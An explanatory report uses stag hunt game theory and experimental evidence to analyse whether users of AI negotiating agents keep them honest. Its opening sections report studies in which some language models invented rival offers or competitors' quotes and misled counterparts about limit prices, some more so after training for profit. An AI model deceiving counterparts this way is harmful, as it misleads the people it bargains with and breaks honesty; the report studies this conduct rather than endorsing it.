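# Risk dominance, tipping points and the unraveling of mutual restraint among users of AI agents

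## Why one user's restraint depends on other users

AI agents are programs that run on language models and carry out tasks, such as bargaining, for a person or an organisation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long trial inside the company that makes the Claude models, agents acting for 69 employees made 186 sales of real belongings, and no human stepped in once bargaining had started. In one sale, the seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent mentioned the repairs it needed and proposed $55, and they settled on the seller's counteroffer of $65.

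Suppose the buyer's agent had falsely added that somebody else was selling a similar bike for $50. The seller's agent could not have checked, and the price might well have dropped. Whether a buyer does better with an agent that invents rival offers depends partly on how other people's agents behave. Honesty may earn a user the most when other agents are honest, but an honest agent among liars repeatedly loses money, which gives its user a reason to replace it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau, or an assurance game. In the story, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes home with nothing.

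### Users, counterparts and restraint

The user is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The counterpart is the person or other user's agent it deals with. A restrained agent does not deceive, exploit or harm others for its user's gain. An unrestrained agent does so whenever its user would gain, whoever made the model.

An agent that is restrained in this sense can still bargain hard. It can open low, refuse to budge and keep quiet about the most its user would pay. In *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, Cramton and Dees (1993) count concealment as deception only when its purpose is to create or support a false belief, which is a reasonable place to draw the line. Anthropic comes close to a written standard for restrained agents in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it asks its models to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation without representing that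 party's interests.

Inventing a rival offer is a failure of restraint, and some language models do it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of models as negotiators, found that some fabricated claims about their alternatives to a deal. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes while negotiating with suppliers in a business simulation by the firm Andon Labs. So a developer's published standard does not guarantee that a given agent is restrained.

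Knowing that a model is open-weight, meaning that others can download, run and alter its trained parameters, is also not enough to tell how truthful an agent using it will be. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. A judge model then scored how truthful each agent had been about its own limit price, from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information without lying) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). The open-weight Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 1.36, level with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7, also closed, had the lowest average of the five models, 1.11. All five averaged below 2, on the misleading side of the scale.

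Open-weight models also differ widely from one another. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 of them as negotiators for a simulated user and found that they represented the user faithfully in 6% to 75% of scenarios, depending on the model. This measures loyalty to the user, not honesty toward the counterpart, but the wide range suggests that open weights don't determine an agent's conduct. They do make retraining possible. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained another open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, with profit as its reward, its honesty fell. Open weights may make it easier for a user to create an unrestrained agent, but someone still has to make it or choose a model that already behaves that way.

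### The payoff table

A user and a counterpart each have an agent that is either restrained or not, so the user's payoff from their deal is one of four numbers.

| | Counterpart's agent is restrained | Counterpart's agent is unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| User's agent is restrained | R | S |
| User's agent is unrestrained | T | P |

The payoffs cover everything the user cares about in the deal, including price, time, failed bargains and later consequences. The table is symmetric, so the counterpart has the same four payoffs with the roles reversed. This symmetry is a simplification for buyers and sellers, and it fits best where the same people both buy and sell.

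The game is a stag hunt when R > T, P > S and R > P. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) gives these conditions for the game's general form. Here, R > T means a user who meets a restrained agent does better by being restrained too. P > S means a user who meets an unrestrained agent does better by dropping restraint. R > P means both users prefer mutual restraint to no restraint by either.

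An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by switching alone. If both agents are restrained, a user who switches gets T instead of R, and if neither is restrained, a user who switches gets S instead of P. Switching leaves the user worse off in both cases, so both outcomes are equilibria. The same reasoning applies to a whole population in which everyone makes the same choice. If only one agent in a pair is restrained, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the restrained side would gain P − S by giving up restraint and the unrestrained side would gain R − T by adopting it.

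Even well-meaning users can get stuck in the bad equilibrium. All of them would prefer the good one, but none of them can get there alone.

### The share of restrained counterparts at which restraint pays

Users mostly face a mixture. Let p be the share of restrained agents among possible counterparts, and suppose that the user meets one of them at random and cannot tell beforehand which sort it is. The user's expected payoffs are:

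Restrained: pR + (1 − p)S

Unrestrained: pT + (1 − p)P

Restraint pays at least as well when the restrained payoff is no smaller than the unrestrained one. Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives p(R − T) = (1 − p)(P − S). The left side is what restraint gains against restrained counterparts, weighted by how often they turn up, and the right side is what it loses against the others. Solving for p gives the break-even share, p*:

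p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Two sets of numbers will serve as running examples.

| | R | T | P | S | R − T | P − S | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4/6 = 2/3 |
| Example B | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

In Example A, a user who expects 80% of counterparts to be restrained gets 8.2 on average from a restrained agent and 7.4 from an unrestrained one. At exactly two thirds both choices yield 7. If the user expects only half of the counterparts to be restrained, restraint yields 5.5 and its absence 6.5, so a user with no ill will toward anyone drops it. In Example B the same even split still favors restraint, by 6.5 to 6. (Game theorists call the action that does better against an even split risk-dominant.)

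When the share of restrained agents is above p*, restraint is the better choice, and users who follow their payoffs raise the share further. When the share is below p*, they lower it. An outcome's basin of attraction is the range of shares from which behavior moves toward that outcome. For restraint, the size of this basin is 1 − p*, which is one third in Example A and 0.6 in Example B.

p* depends only on what a user loses by exploiting a restrained counterpart and what a user loses by being exploited. It does not depend on R − P, the amount by which mutual restraint beats its absence. Adding 100 to both R and T in Example A makes mutual restraint far more valuable but leaves p* at two thirds. Dal Bó and colleagues illustrate this with two games. In both, the players get 1 each if they cooperate and 0 each if neither does, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets −1. In one game the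 cooperator whose partner defects also gets −1, and p* is one third. In the other that cooperator gets −100, and p* is 100/102, or about 0.98. Mutual cooperation is worth the same in both games, but in the second a 3% chance of meeting a defector is enough to make cooperating the worse choice.

The derivation assumes users are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff. If users dislike risk, the basin of restraint is smaller and the break-even share is higher.

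### If exploiting a restrained counterpart pays more

If only T changes in Example A, rising from 8 to 12, an unrestrained agent earns 12 against a restrained counterpart, where restraint would have earned 10. It still earns 5 against an unrestrained one, where restraint would have earned 1. An unrestrained agent therefore does better whatever its counterpart does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both users still earn more from mutual restraint than from its absence, but mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium of one-off play, because each user gains by leaving it. The formula for p* gives 4/2, or 200%. No share of restrained users can be that large, so there is no tipping point of this kind.

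*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with this structure, among others. Each player keeps one unit or puts it into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally among the players. In a group of four, contributing a unit returns only half a unit to the contributor, so a player always ends up with more by keeping it. Yet everyone would end up with two units if all contributed, and with only one if nobody did.

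The same situation can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the payoffs. Willis and colleagues also describe many users' assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everyone if too many of them use it heavily. If an assistant gets faster results by taking more than its share while the rest hold back, its user is in a prisoner's dilemma. If taking extra brings penalties that outweigh the speed, except when everyone else is doing it too, the user is in a stag hunt.

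Repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, as Dal Bó and colleagues note for a suitably simplified version of the repeated game. If T stays at 12 and there is an even chance after each deal that the same two users will deal again, a pair makes two deals on average. Each user picks either an unrestrained agent or a conditional one, which starts out restrained and drops restraint for good once the counterpart has exploited it. Two conditional agents each earn 10 per deal. An unrestrained agent that meets a conditional one earns 12 the first time and 5 in each later deal, an average of 8.5 per deal, while the conditional agent earns 1 and then 5, an average of 3. Two unrestrained agents each earn 5. These averages make the game a stag hunt with R = 10, T = 8.5, P = 5 and S = 3, and p* is about 0.57.

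Retaliation and reputation can deter a lie only if the victim finds out about it. Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, argue that lies about the terms a negotiator would accept are almost impossible to verify, so neither does much to deter them. A made-up rival offer will often be just as hard to expose.

### The stag hunt as an assumption

Treating users as players in a stag hunt assumes something about their payoffs that may well be false for a single sale between strangers. Cramton and Dees imagine a country of rational people who care only about their own material welfare. A bargainer there gains by overstating their alternatives to a deal whenever the other side might believe it. Everyone knows this and discounts what others assert, so a negotiator with a strong position can prove it only by stalling or risking the deal. Distrust leaves both sides worse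 off, so R > P holds. But T falls below R only where people can check claims or pass on reputations.

The best argument that users face a stag hunt comes from the motives of actual negotiators. Dees and Cramton sort negotiators into opportunists, who take advantage whatever others do, idealists, who behave well whatever others do, and pragmatists, who will hold back for moral reasons if they can be reasonably sure that others are holding back too. They think most people are pragmatists. A pragmatist dislikes both cheating an honest person and being cheated while honest, and if both feelings are strong enough to count in the payoffs, then R > T and P > S. However, the account grew out of conversations with executives and lawyers, and it concerns people who do their own lying. Users may mind a lie less when an agent tells it for them, especially if they never read it.

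Experiments with language models roughly show the payoffs when conscience and reputation play no part. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer for profit against an unmodified seller, and in the condition it had trained for, the price moved in its favor by 45% of the total gain available from the trade. One seller they trained pushed the average price above the most the buyer was willing to pay, so the buyer lost money by trading. When they trained both sides together, fewer deals closed and the combined gains fell by up to 14% of the total available. As in a prisoner's dilemma, one side gained a lot by exploiting the other, the exploited side lost, and the total shrank when both sides tried to exploit each other. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained models were already misleading each other, and each negotiation was a one-off that the agents did not remember.

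Before any such training, the models gained very little from lying. An agent that knew both sides' limits tended to mislead the other about its own limits, but still got the smaller share of the gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got 29% as an informed seller. If an agent gains that little from deceit, even a modest penalty for being found out, or a user's modest distaste for deceit, would bring T below R. As agents get better at profiting from deception, that penalty has to grow too, or the game stops being a stag hunt and p* no longer exists.

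## Why the safe choice can win although it pays less

If penalties and conscience do keep users in a stag hunt, both outcomes can sustain themselves, and the definition of an equilibrium does not favor either one. Predicting which one people will reach requires a theory of equilibrium selection. The best known, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), compares equilibria by two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance.

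### The two criteria

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. In a stag hunt between users, mutual restraint is always payoff-dominant, because R > P.

Risk dominance concerns players who are unsure of each other. In the symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher average payoff against an even split:

Restrained: (R + S)/2

Unrestrained: (T + P)/2

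No restraint is risk-dominant when T + P > R + S, which rearranges to

P − S > R − T

By the formula for p*, this holds exactly when p* is above one half. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, calls an action risk-dominant when its basin of attraction is larger than one half. In their own version, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the losses the two players would each take from being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and pick the equilibrium with the larger product. In a symmetric game this gives the same answer.

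In Example A, P − S is 4 and R − T is 2, so no restraint is risk-dominant even though it pays each user 5 instead of 10. The products of the two users' losses from deviating are 16 for no restraint and 4 for mutual restraint. In Example B, P − S is 2 and R − T is 3, so mutual restraint is risk-dominant and also pays more. The risk-dominant outcome is the lower-paying one only when P − S is larger than R − T, as in Example A.

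They also conflict in the previous section's repeated game, where p* was about 0.57. Restraint would be risk-dominant there only if the chance of another deal rose from 50% to more than 6/11, or about 55%.

### Why Harsanyi and Selten put the better outcome first

Where the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium. They thought that risk matters only to players who are uncertain what the others will do. If one equilibrium is better for everybody, the choice is obvious, and rational players can count on one another to make it. A related argument, which goes back to Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining, is that people who could talk would agree on the better outcome, and since they know this, they can reach it without talking.

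*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes a bet that casts doubt on payoff dominance. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both of you gain if both accept, so accepting is the payoff-dominant choice. But your expected gain is positive only if the stranger's probability of accepting is above p* = 0.9. Van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

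Robert Aumann gave a reason why talking might not help. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) discusses his version of the stag hunt at length. In it, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0. A player who has already decided to hunt hares gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if the other also hunts hares. Players therefore have a reason to promise to hunt the stag whether or not they mean it. Both players know this, so the promise carries no information.

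The argument applies whenever T > P, as in both running examples. In Example A, a user with an unrestrained agent earns 8 against a restrained counterpart and 5 against an unrestrained one, so that user has a reason to claim falsely that their agent is restrained. If T were below P, an unrestrained user would have no reason to encourage restraint in others, and announcements could be believable. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes an investment game in which two players can honestly share what they know and reach the efficient outcome, provided that a player who stays out gains nothing from the other's investing. If that player gains even a little, full honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

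Harsanyi and Selten knew of Aumann's argument and conceded in the postscript to their book that free communication might not be enough. They wrote that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality has to build it into the concept of rationality from the start. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi abandoned the payoff-dominance principle in 1995 because Aumann's argument had convinced him. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) sets out his replacement. The new theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these incentives to estimate a probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one.

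Gold and Colman still think that choosing the payoff-dominant outcome can be rational for players who reason as a team. Such players ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect of you?", and in any stag hunt the answer is to cooperate. This works if both players know that they both reason this way, which is a lot to assume of two strangers whose agents are negotiating the price of a bicycle.

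They also object to the 50–50 belief about the other player's choice on which risk dominance seems to rest. If that belief led one player to a definite choice, an equally intelligent player would foresee the choice and respond to it with certainty, so the belief would be false. This seems right as a criticism of simply assuming an even split, and it means risk dominance needs a better justification.

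### How doubt spreads from one signal to the next

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) derives the even split instead of assuming it. In a global game, the players do not know the exact payoffs. Each sees a slightly inaccurate signal of them and knows that the other's signal is slightly inaccurate too. The paper proves that in games with two players and two actions, only the risk-dominant action survives step-by-step elimination of bad choices as the inaccuracy shrinks toward zero.

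In a variant of Example A, a restrained agent still earns R = 10 or S = 1. An unrestrained agent earns 12 against a restrained counterpart and 9 against an unrestrained one, minus an expected penalty c for deception, such as fines, refunds and lost customers. So T = 12 − c and P = 9 − c, and a penalty of 4 gives the payoffs of Example A.

Whatever the counterpart does, exploitation is the better choice if c is below 2, and restraint is the better choice if c is above 8. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt with p* = (8 − c)/6.

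To see how the elimination works, suppose that any penalty from 0 to 10 is equally likely beforehand. Each user privately estimates the penalty. The two users' errors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5.

1. A user whose estimate is below 2 drops restraint, since exploitation looks better regardless of the counterpart.
2. A user who estimates 2.5 would need at least a 91.7% chance that the counterpart is restrained. But there is a 12.5% chance that the counterpart's estimate is below 2, and such a counterpart has already dropped restraint. That leaves at most 87.5%, so this user drops restraint as well. The same calculation rules out restraint for every estimate below about 2.57.
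3. A user who estimates 2.8 needs an 86.7% chance. Counterparts below 2 were too rare to matter to this user, but counterparts below 2.57 are not. The chance of meeting a restrained one is now at most about 71%, and this user gives up restraint too.

Each round moves the boundary further up. The same process runs downward from 8, where restraint is the better choice whatever others do, so the two boundaries move toward each other.

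| Round | No restraint is the only choice left below | Restraint is the only choice left above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 7.43 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 7.01 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 3.82 | 6.18 |
| 7 | 4.15 | 5.85 |
| Limit | 5 | 5 |

The switching point is an estimate of 5. A user with that estimate knows that the counterpart's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so the counterpart is equally likely to be restrained or unrestrained. Both choices then yield 5.5 on average. No other estimate could be the switching point, because a user there would face the same even odds but strictly prefer one of the two actions.

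This answers Gold and Colman's objection, at least within the model. Only a user at the switching point believes in the even split, and for that user the belief is correct. A user who estimates 4, for example, knows that the counterpart's estimate is no higher than 5 and so expects no restraint.

At the penalty of 4 in Example A, users therefore drop restraint, although both would earn 10 with it and only 5 without it. Neither thinks the penalty is near 2, but a user who estimates 4 cannot rule out that the counterpart estimates 3, and a counterpart who estimates 3 cannot rule out that the user estimates 2. If the errors are a tenth as large, the process is slower and the first round reaches only 2.08, but the boundaries still meet at 5.

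In Example B, by contrast, restraint survives. Its payoffs match T = 11 − c, P = 9 − c and S = 3 when the penalty c is 4, which is above the switching point of 3.5.

Few people reason through seven rounds of this, and van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau credited the hunters with much less rationality, since his hunters do not think about the next day. Morris and Shin point out that a much simpler rule leads to the same choices. A player estimates the payoffs, treats every share of cooperators from zero to 100% as equally likely, and picks the action that pays more on average. Their result covers large populations as well as pairs. Risk dominance also appears in models where nobody reasons about others and errors alone move a population between outcomes.

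### What the argument needs

The process can start only if users consider extreme penalties possible, even if very unlikely. If everyone knew for certain that the penalty lay between 3 and 7, no user would ever have an estimate at which exploitation was better regardless of what the counterpart did. The process would then have no first round, and mutual restraint would remain an equilibrium throughout that range.

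The payoffs must also fall short of common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) turned this condition into a general test. Each equilibrium has a number, the lowest probability of others playing their part that makes it worthwhile to play one's own. That number is p* for mutual restraint and 1 − p* for no restraint. Each information structure also has a number, its belief potential, which reflects how far doubts can spread from one player to another. An equilibrium is the only one left if its number is below the belief potential. In Example A, the number is one third for no restraint and two thirds for restraint, so a lower belief potential is enough to establish no restraint.

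For two players with two actions, the exact form of the errors hardly matters. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner showed that small errors also leave a single outcome in a broad class of games with many players and actions, but that the outcome there may depend on fine details of the errors.

A more serious limitation is that the players must be uncertain about a payoff they share. Van Damme and Carlsson show this with a second version of the hunt, in which each hunter may independently come across a hare. The stag is worth 1 to each of two hunters, and a hunter who sees no hare can still save the effort of hunting. If each hunter has a 1% chance of seeing a hare, hunting the stag together remains an equilibrium as long as the saved effort is worth no more than 0.99. If the hunters instead had noisy signals of a common payoff, cooperation would collapse whenever the saved effort was worth more than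 0.5. But giving up is also an equilibrium in the second version, so the model does not predict which one the hunters will reach.

Van Damme and Carlsson think that the choice between the two models depends on the setting. Users of AI agents may well face both kinds of uncertainty. They are all unsure how strictly a marketplace will punish deception, and doubt about this can spread in the way described above. A cash shortage that tempts one seller to cheat is specific to that seller. If such temptations arise independently among users, restraint in Example A can last as long as they affect no more than a third of counterparts.

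### When everyone sees the same information

Private estimates cause the unraveling because no user can be sure what others have seen. Public information, which all users see and know that the others see, works against this. Morris and Shin study a case in which a public forecast and private signals both carry normally distributed errors. Let τ be the standard deviation around the public forecast and σ that of the private errors, with payoffs scaled so that the stag hunt covers a range of length one. There is a single equilibrium for every possible forecast if

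(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

and otherwise there are several for at least some forecasts. The left side grows quickly as τ shrinks, so precise public information can bring back more than one equilibrium.

In the penalty example, the stag hunt covers penalties from 2 to 8, so both standard deviations must be divided by 6. Suppose the public forecast is a penalty of 4, as in Example A, with a standard deviation of 1, and private errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The left side is then 5, which is below 2π (about 6.28), so there is one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, users choose restraint only if their best estimate of the penalty, combining the forecast with their private information, is above about 7.4. This is well above the earlier switching point of 5 because a user who is privately more optimistic than the forecast knows that most others have seen the same discouraging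 forecast.

If the standard deviation around the forecast falls to 0.5, the left side rises to 96 and several equilibria exist. In one, nearly everyone drops restraint. In another, users stay restrained whenever their estimate is above about 2, which is true of nearly all users when the penalty is near 4. So a precise public forecast makes mutual restraint possible again in Example A, but not certain.

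Morris and Shin also argue that public announcements can change behavior more than their content seems to warrant, because each listener also learns what the others have heard. If a marketplace published reliable figures on how often it punished deceptive agents, users could estimate the penalty and would have reason to think that other users had made the same estimate.

### If users dislike risk

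Risk aversion shrinks the basin of restraint, as Dal Bó and colleagues note. The size of the effect can be found by replacing each payoff in the formula for p* with the utility the user gets from it. For a risk-averse user, an extra unit of payoff adds more utility when the payoff is low. In both examples, the loss from showing restraint against an exploiter, P − S, lies at the low end of the payoff range, while the gain from not exploiting a restrained counterpart, R − T, lies at the high end. Risk aversion therefore increases the weight of P − S relative to R − T, which raises p*.

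| | Risk-neutral | Utility is the square root of the payoff | Utility is the logarithm of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| p* in Example A | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| p* in Example B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

With logarithmic utility, Example B crosses one half, so no restraint becomes risk-dominant there too. The switching point in the global game also shifts against restraint. In the variant of Example A, when errors are very small, it rises from a penalty of 5 to 7, so a marketplace would need a considerably harsher penalty to keep cautious users restrained.

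How much this matters probably depends on the user. Someone selling their only car cannot average out a loss over many deals, but a company whose agents close thousands of small deals can, so it should behave almost as if it were risk-neutral. Dal Bó and colleagues used a lottery procedure meant to make players risk-neutral and found no effect on their choices, so the shift may be smaller in practice than in theory.

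## What people do in stag hunt experiments

Economists have paid volunteers to play stag hunts since around 1990, and the results show how often people settle for the safe outcome when a better one is available. Stag is the cooperative action, corresponding to restraint, and hare is the safe one. The players normally cannot talk to each other, and the actions often have neutral names such as "1" and "2". Since neither action involves lying, the experiments leave out whatever reluctance people have to cheat.

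### The first experiments

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil used a stag hunt for whole groups, called the minimum-effort game. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 students each picked an effort from 1 to 7, and each student earned

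$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and $0.70 if everyone picked 1. A student who picked 7 earned only $0.10 if anyone else picked 1.

The students began with widely scattered efforts, but within ten rounds 72% of them had reached the lowest one. In some groups, the experimenters then made effort free, so that picking 7 could never lower a student's earnings. In the first round after this change 84% picked 7, and by the fifth 96% did. When effort became costly again, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds, even though nearly everyone had just been picking 7.

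Group size explains much of this. Suppose a student is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects the others to pick one of those two numbers. Picking 7 pays better on average only if the chance that all the others pick 7 is above 50%. In a group of 15, if the other 14 choose independently, each of them must pick 7 with a probability above 95%. With one partner, a probability above 50% is enough. In *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note that pairs of students who stayed together could reach the efficient outcome in this game, but students who kept changing partners could not.

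The minimum-effort game fits users of AI agents only where one unrestrained agent can spoil the outcome for everybody, such as by crashing a shared service. A two-player game is a better model for agents that bargain with one counterpart at a time. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) made one such game famous. Players who chose hare earned 800 points whatever their partner did, while those who chose stag earned 1,000 if their partner also chose it and nothing otherwise, so p* was 0.8.

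Silva, who collected data from ten stag hunt experiments, reports that 57% of these players chose stag in the first round. At that rate, stag earned about 570 points on average and hare earned 800, so the players had good reason to switch to hare. The share choosing stag fell to 27% a quarter of the way through the 22 rounds and to 3% in the last round. The theory predicts this decline for a population that starts below p*.

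Players always reached the better outcome when both could send a message beforehand, but not always when only one could. Aumann's argument against trusting such promises hardly applies here, because a player who has decided on hare gets 800 either way and gains nothing by misleading the partner. Clark, Kay and Sefton later tested a game in which a hare player did gain from misleading the partner, getting 900 if the partner chose stag and 700 otherwise. According to Devetag and Ortmann, the results support Aumann's view that promises are less credible in such a game. Both running examples in this report are games of this kind.

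### One threshold, different stakes

p* gives the point at which the better choice changes, but not how much a wrong choice costs. In 2001, Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck compared three games that have the same p* but differ in this cost.

| | R | T | P | S | p* | Average loss from choosing stag if half of the others choose hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 0.8 | 15 |
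| Medium stakes | 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Low stakes | 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

If a share p of the others choose stag, hare beats stag on average by

(p* − p) × [(R − T) + (P − S)]

Battalio and colleagues call the sum in square brackets the optimization premium, which is 50, 25 and 15 in the three games. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds. Devetag and Ortmann report that behavior settled down faster when the premium was larger. Across all three games, the share of people choosing stag fell from 63% in the first round to 24% in the last.

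This suggests that the size of users' losses matters as well as p*. If meeting an unrestrained agent costs only a few cents, restraint might survive below p* for quite a while, because users have little reason to reconsider. However, some of the difference between the games may come from how attractive cooperation was, since mutual stag beats mutual hare by only 5 points in the high-stakes game but by 25 and 33 points in the other two.

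### Does a larger basin bring more cooperation?

Dal Bó and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of p* as a predictor. They describe each game by the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is 1 − p*. This is one third in Example A and 0.6 in Example B.

They first pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 players and 18 treatments, and compared choices in the eighth period, the last that every experiment reached. Players chose stag more often when its basin was larger, and this relation was stronger in the eighth period than in the first. But the relation was loose, and among treatments with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 90%. Stag was not risk-dominant in any of these treatments, so risk dominance cannot explain the range. In the two treatments where stag was risk-dominant, most players chose it.

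Differences in procedure account for some of the spread. Among the treatments with a basin of one fifth, stag was more common when the same two people could expect to meet more often. Almost three quarters of the treatments in the older experiments had a basin between one fifth and one third, which is only a small part of the possible range.

Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment in which 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 periods. In every game, mutual stag paid 90 points and mutual hare 60, while the payoffs for playing hare against stag (T) and stag against hare (S) varied. In each period, students had a partner they had not played before. Their pay depended on one randomly drawn game from one period, at $35 per 100 points.

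| T | S | p* | Basin of stag | Chose stag in period 1 | Chose stag in period 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 39% | 11% |
| 85 | 30 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 51% | 21% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 56% | 36% |
| 45 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 43% | 19% |
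| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 73% | 84% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 73% | 91% |
| 25 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 81% | 96% |
| 45 | 40 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 84% | 96% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

The share of stag choices fell from 44% to 10% in the game with the same basin as Example A, and rose from 74% to 80% in the game with the same basin as Example B. The size of the basin made little difference when hare was risk-dominant, but a large difference when stag was. Dal Bó and Fréchette's earlier analysis of fifteen experiments on indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas showed the same pattern. This is discouraging for users who rely on repeated dealings to keep each other honest, because the basin of restraint in the repeated game described earlier was below one half.

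The game with T = 85 and S = 40 is an exception. Its basin is only 0.2, yet half of the students still chose stag in the last period, more than in the game with a basin of 0.53. A likely reason is that mistakes reduced payoffs only slightly, since this game has the smallest optimization premium of the sixteen.

Groups playing the same game could also behave very differently. In the game with a basin of 0.57, players chose stag 57% of the time on average, but the share choosing stag rose above 90% in one of the four sessions and fell below 20% in another.

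Stag was also more common when students played just one of the games instead of all sixteen. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with another 134 students and found it both in the game with a basin of 0.6 and in the one with a basin of 0.38. In the 0.38 game, stag had dropped to 20% when students played it as one of the sixteen. When it was their only game, the rate of stag was high and rising, even though hare is risk-dominant in it.

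The researchers suspected that sixteen games were too much to think about, so they made the single games harder by adding three more actions. This hardly changed the results. But in the first period, students chose stag more often in a game if the games next to it on the screen had larger basins, so people apparently do not judge each game entirely on its own payoffs. A user who has met many dishonest agents in one marketplace may well expect the same in the next, even if the penalties there are stricter.

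### When the payoffs keep changing

Carrying expectations from one game to the next can also help a group. In 2000, Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight people play 75 slightly different stag hunts in a row. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, stag paid 1 if the partner also chose it and 0 otherwise. Hare paid x whatever the partner chose, so p* equaled x. The experimenters drew x at random for each round and kept switching the labels of the two actions, so that nobody could rely on repeating "action 1".

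| | Chose stag when x was below 0.5 | Chose stag when x was above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 rounds | 85% | 65% |
| Last 10 rounds | almost 100% | about 90% |

By the end, players nearly always chose stag, even when hare was risk-dominant. In *Coordination and Transfer*, Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) repeated the experiment with twelve groups. Eight settled on stag, meaning at least 80% of their choices in the last 15 rounds were stag, and a ninth fell just short of that threshold. No group settled on the risk-dominant choice or on hare.

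That paper grew out of a $5 bet between Van Huyck, who thought that groups that had learned to choose stag would also do well in a minimum-effort game, and Cooper, who thought they would not. They tested this with two groups of eight that had learned to cooperate in the stag hunts, and both groups quickly fell to the lowest effort. If each player has an 80% chance of cooperating, one partner will probably cooperate, but the chance that all seven others will is only 21%.

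Varying the payoffs also makes an experiment resemble a global game, where theory predicts that players make the risk-dominant choice. Experimenters tested this with a stag hunt in which stag paid 500 if the partner joined in and 100 if not, so the theory predicted that players would switch to hare once it was worth more than about 300. Some groups knew the exact value of hare and others had only private signals, but both behaved much alike and came close to choosing stag whenever hare was worth less than 500. With private signals, individual switching points lay between 289 and 511.

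So the unraveling that the theory predicts largely failed to happen, even under conditions designed to produce it. The players seem to have started out hopeful and become more cautious only if others let them down. They had not worked through rounds of elimination. But the setting favored choosing stag, because each player's payoff was averaged over games with all seven other group members, and everybody learned after each round how many had chosen stag.

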